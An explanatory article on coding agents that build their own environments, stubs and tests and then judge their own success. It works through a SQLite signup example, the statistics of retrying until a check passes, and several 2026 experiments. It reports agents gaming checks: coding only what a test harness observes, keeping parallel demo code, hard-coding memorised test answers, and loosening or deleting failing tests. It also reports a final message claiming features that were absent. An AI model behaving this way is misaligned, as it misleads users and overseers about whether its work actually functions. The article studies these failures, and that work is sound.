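# When coding agents build the environment they then use to judge their own success

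## How a coding agent comes to grade its own work

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop that the model itself ends. When a person types a request such as "add a signup page", the agent changes the files, usually runs something to see whether the code works, and returns a message describing what it did. Often nobody has supplied tests or an environment to run them in, so the agent sets up the environment, builds stand-ins for whatever else is missing and writes the tests. Any environment, stand-in or test that the agent makes and then uses to judge its own work is a self-built check.

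A check that an agent builds for itself can be sound, but it can also pass when the software does not work, because the build environment differs from the target environment. The build environment is the operating system, packages, services, settings and data that the agent builds and runs the software with. The target environment is where the software must finally work, such as a company's production server or a user's laptop.

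### From request to final message

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle OpenAI built. A program around the model, called the harness, joins the user's request to standing instructions, a list of available tools and a short note on the working directory, then sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a request for an action such as running a shell command. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call. That message may be a question, but it typically announces a result, as in Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

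So the loop stops because of something in the model's output. The basic cycle has no separate step where anything outside the model confirms that the files are right, so any confirmation comes from commands the model chose to run.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, a user asks the agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the suite again. This project already has tests, and they fail for the right reason. Often neither is true when a user requests a new feature. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide to running Claude Code for longer stretches, uses the example of adding a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns "something it believes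 works", which the user then checks by hand. The agent stops when it judges the task complete or needs more information.

The same guide describes another arrangement, in which the user states a goal and a second model checks whether it has been met each time the first tries to stop. The model that did the work then no longer decides when to stop. This helps less if the goal is "all tests pass", because the result still depends on which tests exist and what they run against.

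### What the agent's machine lacks

Almost all software has dependencies, which are other software it needs to run. Some are packages that the agent can download. Others are services that the program uses over a network while it runs, such as a database or an outgoing mail server. The Twelve-Factor App, a well-known set of rules for building web applications, calls these *backing services*.

Even installing packages can be difficult. A project may also need system libraries, a particular language version and environment variables, and the written instructions are often incomplete. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested simple fixed installation scripts on active GitHub projects, excluding those with several competing configuration files or a ready-made container recipe. The scripts succeeded on 62 of 391 Python projects and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin projects, even though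 the standard for success was modest. Python projects passed if an automatic scan of the code found no missing packages, and Java and Kotlin projects passed if they built. Someone has to work out what the remaining projects need, and increasingly a coding agent does this.

A coding agent works on a deliberately restricted machine. Many agents run in a container, a sealed-off compartment of a computer with its own files, packages and settings, which an operator can create quickly and throw away afterwards. As OpenAI explains in *Agent approvals & security*, a Codex task in the cloud has two phases. First, a setup script runs and can use the network to install packages. The system then removes any configured secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and starts the agent, which is offline by default. These restrictions reduce the risks of internet access, which OpenAI's *Agent internet access*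 describes as including web pages with instructions that hijack the agent and leaks of private code or keys. But without a network connection or a key, an agent cannot, for example, call a company's payment provider to test its payment code.

Claude Code's cloud sessions are less bare. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, each session gets a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a new copy of the project. By default, it can reach the common package registries. Anything the user installed or configured only on their own computer is absent. The machine runs Ubuntu Linux on one type of processor, regardless of what the user's own computer runs. PostgreSQL, a widely used database server, is already installed, but the agent has to start it. So a service that seems to be missing is sometimes only stopped, and the agent could have started the real one with a single command.

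In other cases the agent has no such option. A container has no phone camera, factory sensor or customer records, and perhaps no graphics card. The project may have no tests for a feature the agent has just written. The agent can then build a check, ask the user for what is missing, or stop with the work unchecked. Sometimes it continues with what it has. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an agent notes that a network fault has blocked the package installation and adds that it will "try running jest anyway", jest being the project's test program.

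### Tests, stand-ins and oracles

A unit test tests one small piece of code, such as the function that checks whether an e-mail address is well formed, while an integration test tests several pieces together, such as the code that takes data from a web form and stores it in a database. Teams usually run both automatically under continuous integration. IEEE's *Continuous integration* describes this as developers merging their work into a shared codebase at least daily, with every merge triggering a build and a test run.

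Tests often replace a real dependency, such as a database or payment service, with an object called a mock. A stub is a scripted response that the mock gives when the code calls it. Specialists define these terms more narrowly. In *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, Fowler (2007) reserves "mock" for an object that also checks whether the code called it in the expected way, and uses "fake" for a working but simplified substitute, such as a database held in memory. Other programmers tend to call all of these mocks, and Hora and Robbes (2026) use the word the same way when they count mocks in real projects in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*

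Every test also needs a test oracle, which determines whether a result counts as correct. The oracle may be an expected value written into the test, the output of an older program, or a person looking at a screen. A self-test is one that the agent chose or wrote and ran before finishing. If the agent wrote the test, it normally supplied the oracle too. Hidden tests are kept from the agent and run on its finished work by someone else, so the agent can't use them to write its code or its own tests. Researchers use hidden tests as a substitute for the target environment, which they can rarely observe.

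### A signup service on the wrong database

Suppose a company asks an agent to build a signup service. When a visitor enters a name and an e-mail address, the service stores both, along with the URL of the page that referred the visitor, and sends a welcome e-mail. In production the data will go into PostgreSQL, where the column for the referring URL is a VARCHAR(255), which holds at most 255 characters. The agent's container has no PostgreSQL server, mail account or customer data.

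The agent first constructs a database, meaning that it builds a working part of the environment. It installs SQLite, a small engine that runs inside the application and needs no server, and creates the company's table there. SQLite stores and returns rows, and most ordinary queries behave as they would elsewhere, but it is a different database from the one the service will use.

The agent writes a stub mail sender that reports success whenever the service calls it but sends no message. Fowler uses a similar stub as a teaching example. His stub counts the messages sent, and he points out that his test doesn't check whether the message had the right recipient or contents.

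Finally, the agent simplifies, making the conditions easier without changing the components. It makes up ten users with short names, valid addresses, no duplicates and short referring links. An agent could do this even with a real PostgreSQL server and a real mail account, by feeding them only these ten rows.

All the self-tests pass. Ten rows go in, ten rows come out, and the mail sender reports ten successes.

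Then a visitor arrives from an advertisement through a 300-character link that includes tracking codes. SQLite would have stored the link because it treats column types as advisory. It will even store a 2,000-character string in a VARCHAR(50) column, without an error or truncation. PostgreSQL rejects the link with the error "value too long for type character varying(255)", and the signup fails. According to PostgreSQL's *Character Types*, the server silently cuts the excess only if it consists entirely of spaces or if the program explicitly converts the value to the shorter type. Neither exception applies to an ordinary insert of a web address. The agent's result was a false green, which is a self-test that passes although the work fails the hidden tests or fails in the target environment.

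Either of two shortcuts the agent took was enough to hide this fault. The agent's ten tidy rows would have fitted in PostgreSQL, and SQLite would have accepted a 300-character link. The error appears only when a link that long goes into PostgreSQL, so a reviewer who corrects just one shortcut may see the tests pass again and feel reassured. Separately, because the mail stub never reports a failure, the tests never run the code that handles messages the mail provider rejects.

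SQLite also leaves foreign key enforcement off by default, so a new user's row can point to a subscription plan that does not exist. It will store the text "wxyz" in a column meant for integers. But it treats the number 1 and the text "1" as unequal, while the other major databases treat them as equal. A query that works in production could therefore fail on the agent's machine, and the agent may then change code that was correct.

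Human developers run into the same problem. SQLite's documentation warns about developers who get an application working on SQLite and then move to PostgreSQL for deployment, and The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity* uses the same two databases to show how code that passed its tests can fail in production. It advises running the same type and version of each service in every environment, which it says modern packaging tools have made easy. This is good advice for an agent too, where its container permits it.

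### Tampering, and the ordinary use of stand-ins

Nobody supplied the signup agent with a check, and it had a practical reason for each thing it made. This differs from tampering with a grader, where an agent defeats a valid check. If the company had supplied its own acceptance tests, for example, the agent could have tampered by editing them so that they always passed, or by finding the expected answers and copying them into the program. A pass means little in either case, but the remedies differ. To guard against tampering, a company can make its tests read-only or keep them where the agent cannot reach them. Neither measure helps with the signup service, which has no supplied test to protect.

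Some cases fall in between. If the agent switches the company's integration test from PostgreSQL to SQLite, it has altered someone else's check, though perhaps only so that the test can run without a PostgreSQL server. Whether this counts as tampering depends largely on what the agent was allowed to change and whether it disclosed the change.

Using a stand-in for a real component is legitimate in itself. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007), a standard catalogue of the technique, recommends one when the real component is unavailable, when it cannot produce the result that the test needs, or when running it would do harm. A test suite that emailed real customers, for example, would do harm. Stand-ins can also make tests faster. Meszaros's team once replaced its database with simple tables in memory and found that its tests ran 50 times faster. A stub can make a test harder as well as easier.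 The signup agent could have used a few lines of code to write what Meszaros calls a saboteur, a stub that returns errors on purpose to test how the software handles them.

However, Meszaros says that at least one test should run without the stand-in, because a test that uses it exercises the software in a different configuration from the one in production. Hora and Robbes similarly note that a mock gives assurance only as far as it matches the real implementation, and that the two can diverge as the real code changes. A human developer who built the SQLite version would probably remember that they still had to run the tests on PostgreSQL, but a user who receives an agent's work knows only what the final message and the files disclose.

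The signup agent could truthfully write that its tests pass on SQLite with a stubbed mail sender and ten sample users, and that it has not tried PostgreSQL or sent any mail. The company would then know what to run next. If the agent instead wrote, after the same run, that signup works and all tests pass, it would be presenting a pass against the stand-ins as a pass against the real database and mail service, and the company may deploy because of it.

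## Why a self-built check can pass when the software is wrong

The signup agent's tests missed a fault because they ran on the wrong database, with data too simple to expose it. Other faults go undetected even when the test environment matches the real one, because the agent builds the same mistaken idea into both the code and the test.

### One misreading, written twice

Suppose the company's request also said that nobody may sign up twice with the same e-mail address. The agent takes "the same" to mean identical character by character, so its code gives Ana@example.com and ana@example.com separate accounts, although the company wanted to treat them as one person. The agent then writes a test that signs up ana@example.com twice, and the test passes because the code refuses the second attempt. It may also add a test that the capitalised address gets its own account. Both tests would pass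 even on a real PostgreSQL server with a real mail account. The fault is in the test oracle, the expected results that the tests check against, which came from the same misreading of the request as the code.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many fewer faults a model's tests detect when the model has already seen the faulty code. They had five language models solve short programming tasks and kept wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. The models then wrote tests, and a test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code, in the same conversation, detected about 14%.

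When a model could see the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explained the difference in detection. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code visible but still caught it more often, which suggests that their expected values were better.

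Most of the models were small, and the researchers chose faults that are hard to catch, so these percentages may not hold for agents working on whole projects. But the comparison is fair, since both sets of tests were run on the same faults. Having the models write tests without seeing the code is also a limited remedy, because those tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

Having a different agent write the tests may help less than one would hope. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-launch decision program independently, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed an entry test were run on a million random inputs. Two or more versions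 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions wrongly used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. An agent that makes this mistake would probably expect the same wrong answer when testing another agent's version.

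The overlap was far from complete, though. In that campaign, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. When Ron and colleagues took the majority vote of every possible group of three versions, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. So a second agent's opinion helps, but less than it would if agents made unrelated mistakes.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. It describes development as a loop in which a person or agent revises an implementation until an evaluator, such as a test suite, code review or mathematical proof, accepts it. The evaluator compares the implementation with written requirements, under a set of assumptions, called a model, about the conditions in which the software will run. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible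 want and the written requirements. The model gap is the difference between the assumed operating conditions and the real ones.

The signup service had a requirement gap because "the same e-mail address" did not specify whether capitals count. It also had a model gap because SQLite, the stub mail sender and the ten tidy users differed from production. Krentsel and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a stub for an outside service ignores that service's limit on how many requests it accepts. They distinguish both gaps from an evaluation gap, where the evaluator misses a breach of the written requirements under the assumed conditions. This would happen if the requirements forbade empty names and no test submitted one. More thorough tests can narrow the evaluation gap, and a formal proof can close it, but neither reveals what the requirements left out or how production differs from the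 assumed conditions.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe a system of coding agents they built to write key-value stores from a specification and keep revising them for speed. A key-value store, their main example, is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one version was about six times faster. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads.

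The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed by a fixed formula. The agent had noticed this, so its database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark requested it. The answers matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed, and without the values the whole workload fitted in memory. But a real user would have lost data such as customer photos, which can't be recalculated from a key.

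Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. The requirements did not say that the database must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. The model gap alone arguably explains the failure, because an example specification in Liu and colleagues already requires a read to return the last value written, and this database would break that rule as soon as the values became unpredictable. Krentsel and colleagues suggest putting randomness that the database can't reconstruct into the values, and adding tests that restart the database or run it short of memory.

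The researchers supplied the original checks in this case. An agent that builds its own checks has more room for error. In the loop that Krentsel and colleagues describe, the requirements, the assumed conditions and the evaluator stay fixed while the implementation changes. The signup agent chose the database, the stub and the tests, so it could put one wrong assumption into all of them. Suppose it wrongly believes that the mail provider's software has a function called "send_bulk". Calling that function in the real software produces an error at once, but if the agent has also written a mock with a "send_bulk" function, the test passes.

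### Stopping at the first pass

Coding agents often keep working until their check passes, which affects how likely passing code is to be right. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent's code is right half the time, and its check passes 95% of right code and 40% of wrong code. Out of 1,000 attempts, 475 of the 500 right ones pass, and so do 200 of the 500 wrong ones. So 475 of the 675 attempts that pass, or about 70%, are right.

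Now let the agent discard every attempt that fails and write a new one until something passes. It reports success on every task, but each success is still one pass on the same check, so it is still right about 70% of the time. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all, the chance of ending up with right code after at most *N* attempts is

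(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

In the illustration, *a* is 0.475 and *s* is 0.675. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches *a* / *s*, about 0.70, and more attempts cannot raise it above that.

| Attempts allowed | Agent reports success | Success is real | Success is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 62.9% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 68.0% | 28.6% |
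| No limit | 100% | 70.4% | 29.6% |

Redrawing produces more working software, but it also produces more false successes and removes the failure reports that would have helped the user find the faults.

An agent that controls its own check can also pass by changing the check. It can widen a tolerance, delete a failing case or replace a dependency with a mock. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are right, and the agent loosens the check until wrong code passes 80% of the time, while right code still passes 95% of the time. Then 475 right attempts and 400 wrong ones pass, so only about 54% of passes are right, barely more than the 50% the user could have assumed without any test. Some changes to a failing test are proper repairs, because the test itself may be wrong, but the agent sees only that the code and the test disagree, not which one is wrong.

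The likelihood ratio measures what a pass is worth:

P(pass given right) / P(pass given wrong)

The odds that the code is right after a pass equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. The illustration starts at even odds. The original check has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so a pass raises the odds to 2.4 to 1, a 70% chance that the code is right. After the loosening, the ratio is about 1.2. At a ratio of 1, a pass doesn't change the odds, no matter how many tests ran. A check that passed only 5% of wrong code would have a ratio of 19 and would raise the chance from 50% to 95%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the agent gets a task right only one time in ten, a pass on the original check raises the chance to only 21%.

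Wrong code can pass because a valid test doesn't exercise the fault, or because the test is broken in a way that matches the wrong output. *BACE* (2026), a method for generating code and tests together, treats these cases separately, while the 40% in the illustration combines them. Running more of the code helps with the first case but not with a misreading that the code and the test share. *CVeDRL* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of generated tests, that a pass raises confidence only if the chance that a test's assertion is valid exceeds 1 / (1 + coverage), where coverage is the average share of the program that the tests exercise. At 50% coverage, the assertion must be valid more than two thirds of the time.

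### Where the illustration is too simple

Real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent's code is right 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average is still 50%, and if the agent makes one attempt per task, code that passes is still right about 70% of the time. But if the agent retries each task until it passes, it also reports success on all the hard tasks, where only 21% of passing code is right. Across both halves, its reported successes are then right just 58% of the time.

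*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern on short Python problems with human-written tests. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and with further attempts on the hard ones, a growing share of the solutions that passed were wrong. If a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best policy for all four models in that comparison was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free.

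The false-pass rate also varies with the model that wrote the code. Iyengar found that wrong solutions from stronger models passed a benchmark's tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, both old models now. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones seem harder to catch, so a rate measured on one model may be too low for its successor. Tests also vary widely. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 model-written tests and found two main groups, permissive tests that most programs passed and strict tests that most programs failed. An average rate of 40% could therefore come from a mixture in which few individual tests are close to 40%.

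A coding agent usually reads the error message and edits its existing code rather than starting over. If the message identifies the real fault, later attempts will be better than the first, and 70% is too pessimistic. But the agent may instead fit the code to the particular test cases. This could appear as a deployment gap, meaning a higher score on the cases available during development than on hidden ones.

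### When a pass is good evidence

A self-built check is informative if wrong code would probably fail it. That is more likely when the expected results come from somewhere other than the code, such as the request, a published standard or worked examples from the user. Adding a second, independent check also helps. Suppose the code has a 50% chance of being right, and right code is 2.4 times as likely as wrong code to pass each check. Passing the first check raises that chance to about 70%. Passing the second raises it to about 85% if the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, but leaves it at about 70% if the second passes exactly the same wrong code as the first.

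Real judges fall somewhere in between. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement made no useful difference on the mathematics problems, but it raised the share of correct final answers on a set of science questions by up to 4.8 percentage points.

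*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a self-built check that worked. An agent had to repair Sphinx, a documentation generator, and its first patch changed an unrelated part of the code. An agent-written test failed and displayed the garbled output, which led the repairing agent to the right file. The test was frozen throughout, so the agent could not loosen it. The final patch passed this test and the official ones, which included a form of input the agent-written test did not cover. This is one hand-picked case, and the final patch still contained the unrelated edit.

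A check that uses real dependencies relies less on what the agent knows. PostgreSQL rejects the 300-character link whether or not the agent remembered the column's limit.

When an agent is changing an existing program, it can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, without having to work out the right answers itself. Krentsel and colleagues consider this an advantage of improving existing software over writing it from scratch. They also point out that the old version may have faults, and that agreement covers only the inputs tried. If no test stores a four-megabyte value, the comparison doesn't show what the new version does with one. When there are few enough possible inputs, the agent can try them all. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, running all 65,536 pairs of inputs would settle whether it adds correctly, though not how fast it is or how much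 power it uses.

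## Experiments that change which checks the agent has

To remedy weak self-built checks, researchers have tried giving agents better checks written by someone else and asking agents to write more tests of their own. They kept the task the same and changed little besides the checks. In one experiment, supplying good tests raised scores sharply but also changed what the agents built. Asking agents to write more or fewer tests made little difference to how many bugs they fixed.

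### A table library, with and without browser tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had a coding agent translate a data table from one web framework, React, to another, Angular. The original is about 5,800 lines of code from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. Users can sort its rows, select them, resize the columns and move around with the arrow keys. The written task was to reproduce all this as a library of reusable parts that other developers could put into their own applications, "not as monolithic demos". The agent could read and run the original to settle any question about how the table should behave.

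The agent was GitHub Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It worked in a container with internet access and could install anything.

The researchers had 222 tests that click and type in the table in a web browser and check what happens. The original passes all of them. A browser cannot open a library directly, so the tests need a demo application, a set of sample pages that display the table.

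In the first condition, the agent had no access to these tests. It was instructed to verify its work against the original and to stop when it believed the work was complete and correct. In the second, it could run the tests as often as it liked and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions omitted that caution, and the agent was to stop when the tests passed "and you've covered what the task requires". Each model did the task three times in each condition, for a total of 18 runs.

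| Condition | Opus 4.7, tests passed | Opus 4.7, parts bypassed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | GPT-5.5, parts bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The columns headed "parts bypassed" count how many of four parts of the table worked in the demo without using the library.

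Without the researchers' tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. They could have installed a browser and compared their version with the original, but instead they wrote 1 to 11 files of unit tests per run, which did not cover what happens when a user clicks or drags. One agent considered a test in a headless browser (one without a visible window) but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic." Its own tests passed, but its library failed 33 of the researchers' tests.

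With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222.

### Finding out which code the tests ran

A score of 222 means the demo behaves correctly, but the library may still be useless, because a demo can contain its own code for sorting or selecting rows. Ma and colleagues therefore audited the four parts of the table that must keep track of something as the user works: row selection, sorting, column resizing and arrow-key navigation. For each part, they found the code in the library and counted the places where the demo called it.

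They sorted the results into three categories. A part is in use if the demo calls the library's code for it. It is unused ("L2" in the paper) if the library has code for it but the demo has its own copy and never calls the library's. It is absent ("L1") if the library has no code for it, or only code that draws it on the screen.

The researchers audited 48 parts across the 12 runs with tests available and found 12 unused and 8 absent. At least one part was unused or absent in 7 of the runs. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent's code passed 221 tests with all four parts absent. The agent had put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library directory, so another developer would have had nothing to import. Its final message still listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among what it had implemented.

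Counting calls in the source code can mislead, so the researchers confirmed the verdicts with an ablation, in which they disabled one piece of a program to see what depended on it. For column resizing, they used two runs, one with each model, that had passed all 222 tests, including the 29 on resizing. In each library, they replaced the contents of the method that stores a column's new width with code that does nothing, keeping the method's name and inputs so that the program would still compile. Then they reran the 29 resizing tests on the agent's own demo.

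In the Opus 4.7 run, 12 of the 29 tests now failed, because the demo had been using the library and without it the columns stopped changing width. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed, because that demo had its own resizing function, which did the same arithmetic, and had never called the library's version.

The researchers repeated this for every unused part and for two parts the audit had listed as in use. Disabling the 12 unused parts changed no results. Disabling arrow-key navigation where the demo used it cut the number of passing tests from 34 to 19 in one run and from 34 to 27 in another.

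An unused part is arguably harder to notice than a missing one. A reviewer who opens the project finds a library with a sorting service and a test report with no failures, and has no obvious reason to suspect that the tests never ran the service and that it may not work.

### How a good test suite can pass without the product

A correct library with a proper demo would have passed all of these 222 tests, and the agents didn't edit the tests or copy out their answers. But the tests only opened pages and operated the table on them, so any code that made those pages behave correctly would pass, wherever it was. No test covered the written task's requirement that other developers be able to reuse the parts.

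This is what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap, because the evaluator missed a violation of a written requirement. A library's target environment is another team's application, and no test ran the library inside one.

Once the tests pass, they therefore give an agent no reason to finish the library. Notes the agents wrote while working suggest that some of them were thinking this way. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the test program). The library it delivered had no code for selection, sorting or resizing.

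The tests also affected work that they didn't measure. All three Opus 4.7 runs without the tests produced unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package. None of the six Opus 4.7 runs with the tests produced either, even the four whose demos used the library throughout. The runs with the tests were also much longer, at 65 to 221 minutes compared with roughly 17 to 27, and the agent ran the test program 35 to 114 times per run.

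In one GPT-5.5 run under the cautious instructions, the agent had the tests but never ran them. It displayed the test program's help text once, built a library without a demo and finished in about nine minutes. The researchers then connected the library to their own demo, and it passed 161 tests, within the range of the runs without tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents bypass the library when they engage with the tests, and that merely having the tests available is not enough.

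One run is weak evidence for that. An agent has to build a demo before it can use the tests, and without one it has nowhere to put a second copy of the sorting code. The same problem affects the comparison with the first condition, where the researchers wrote the demos for all six runs and made them call the library, so they could not have found an unused part. They also recorded no absent parts in those runs, although one Opus 4.7 library had no component for arrow-key navigation. The zeros in the table's first row are therefore partly a product of the method. The evidence from the runs with tests doesn't depend on that comparison, since the ablation shows directly that the libraries were unused.

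The instructions in the third condition made passing the tests part of the rule for when to stop, so an agent that concentrated on the tests was partly following instructions. The second condition is more informative because both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests there left three parts of the library unused despite the caution. All three Opus 4.7 runs with the caution kept the library in use, compared with one of three without it, but six runs are too few to attribute the difference to the wording.

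The experiment used one task with three runs per combination, and both models now have successors. The figure of 7 in 12 shows that the failure can happen with good tests and a clear request, but it is not an estimate of how often it does.

### Do other experiments with supplied tests agree?

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, got a different result. Their builder, the newer model Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. It had a specification of ten requirements for each service and a small set of visible tests, and it added its own tests. In all 15 runs, the finished program also passed the hidden tests.

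The services were small and the specifications precise, which probably explains much of the difference. Another likely reason is that each service was a single piece of code that the tests called directly. There was no demo between the tests and the product, so the agent could not pass by putting the behaviour outside the product.

The builder's tests were weaker than its code. The researchers took 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one deliberate error, and checked which errors the tests detected. The builder's tests detected 85% on average, while tests that the same model wrote in a fresh conversation, without the builder's notes or tests, detected up to 95%. Several of the missed errors involved rules that the builder had followed correctly but never tested. For example, a payment request carries a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice, and the key has to belong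 to the user rather than to one login session. The builder got this right every time, but its tests would not have detected a later change that broke it.

Results for larger programs look more like those of the table experiment. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents received tests of each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but those running Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

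Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving its purpose. Some of the gap clearly was reward hacking, since one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. But an agent that wasn't cheating would produce the same gap if its program's features didn't yet work together. Every agent also had the visible tests, so the experiment can't show whether the programs would have been better or worse without them. The table experiment includes that comparison, though a flawed one.

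Supplied tests can also help with work that they don't directly cover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same codebase, once with the human-written tests for earlier requests visible and once with them hidden. The tests for the current request stayed hidden both times. The paper reports that seeing the earlier tests raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The agent could use them to tell when it had broken something that already worked, and to learn which names and conventions later code was expected to follow. An agent can't pass the next request's tests by satisfying the old ones, which may be why this arrangement was safer.

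### Asking for more tests, or fewer

In most of these experiments, somebody had written tests for the agent. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looks at tests that agents write for themselves while fixing bugs. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent gets the issue's text and a copy of the project from before the issue was fixed, in an environment that already works. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's fix is right.

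The researchers first analysed 3,000 published runs, covering six models on all 500 issues. The agent program was deliberately simple and gave the model little more than a command line. Its prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the rest to the model.

How often a model wrote test files was only weakly related to how many issues it solved. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8% overall, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote them on 83.6% and solved 74.4%. Agents also ran their test files more often on issues they failed to solve, an average of 6.5 times compared with 4.8 on issues they solved. Difficult issues probably lead to both more testing and more failures, so these figures can't show whether the tests helped.

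The researchers then changed the prompt and reran four of the models on the same issues. They told two models that had room to test more to write at least one new test file, and told two frequent test writers not to write any. This added 2,000 runs, bringing the total to 5,000.

| Model | Instruction | Issues where test writing changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
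|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and they largely determine what a run costs. Without the test files, Kimi used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer issues out of 500. None of the changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant, and neither was Gemini's small reduction in tokens.

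GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Chen and colleagues ran each issue only once per prompt and models often give different results on the same task.

The tests may still have helped. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the true loss could be as large as 32 issues in 500. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it gained 28 solutions and lost 49. This is only weak evidence that the tests helped, because the subset was chosen after the runs and the significance tests cover only the totals.

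Agents in every group could still test their code without writing new test files, by running the project's existing tests or trying out a line of code at the command line. The experiment therefore changed only one kind of self-built check.

### What the test files contained

Many of the files were not tests in the usual sense. In files from the five models that wrote enough of them, Chen and colleagues counted assertions, which stop with an error if a result fails a condition, and print statements, which display a value. They found 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that printed values from the running program, or about five prints for every assertion.

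A file that only prints values will run without an error unless the program crashes, even if the values are wrong. The model then serves as the test oracle, reading the output and deciding whether it looks right. This can be a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, and a human programmer might do the same, but it leaves no check that someone else can rerun to get a pass or a fail.

Between 51% and 60% of the assertions in each model's files required an exact value. That value can come from the same misreading that produced the fix, as it did in the signup example with capitalised e-mail addresses.

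### Taking away the ability to run the code

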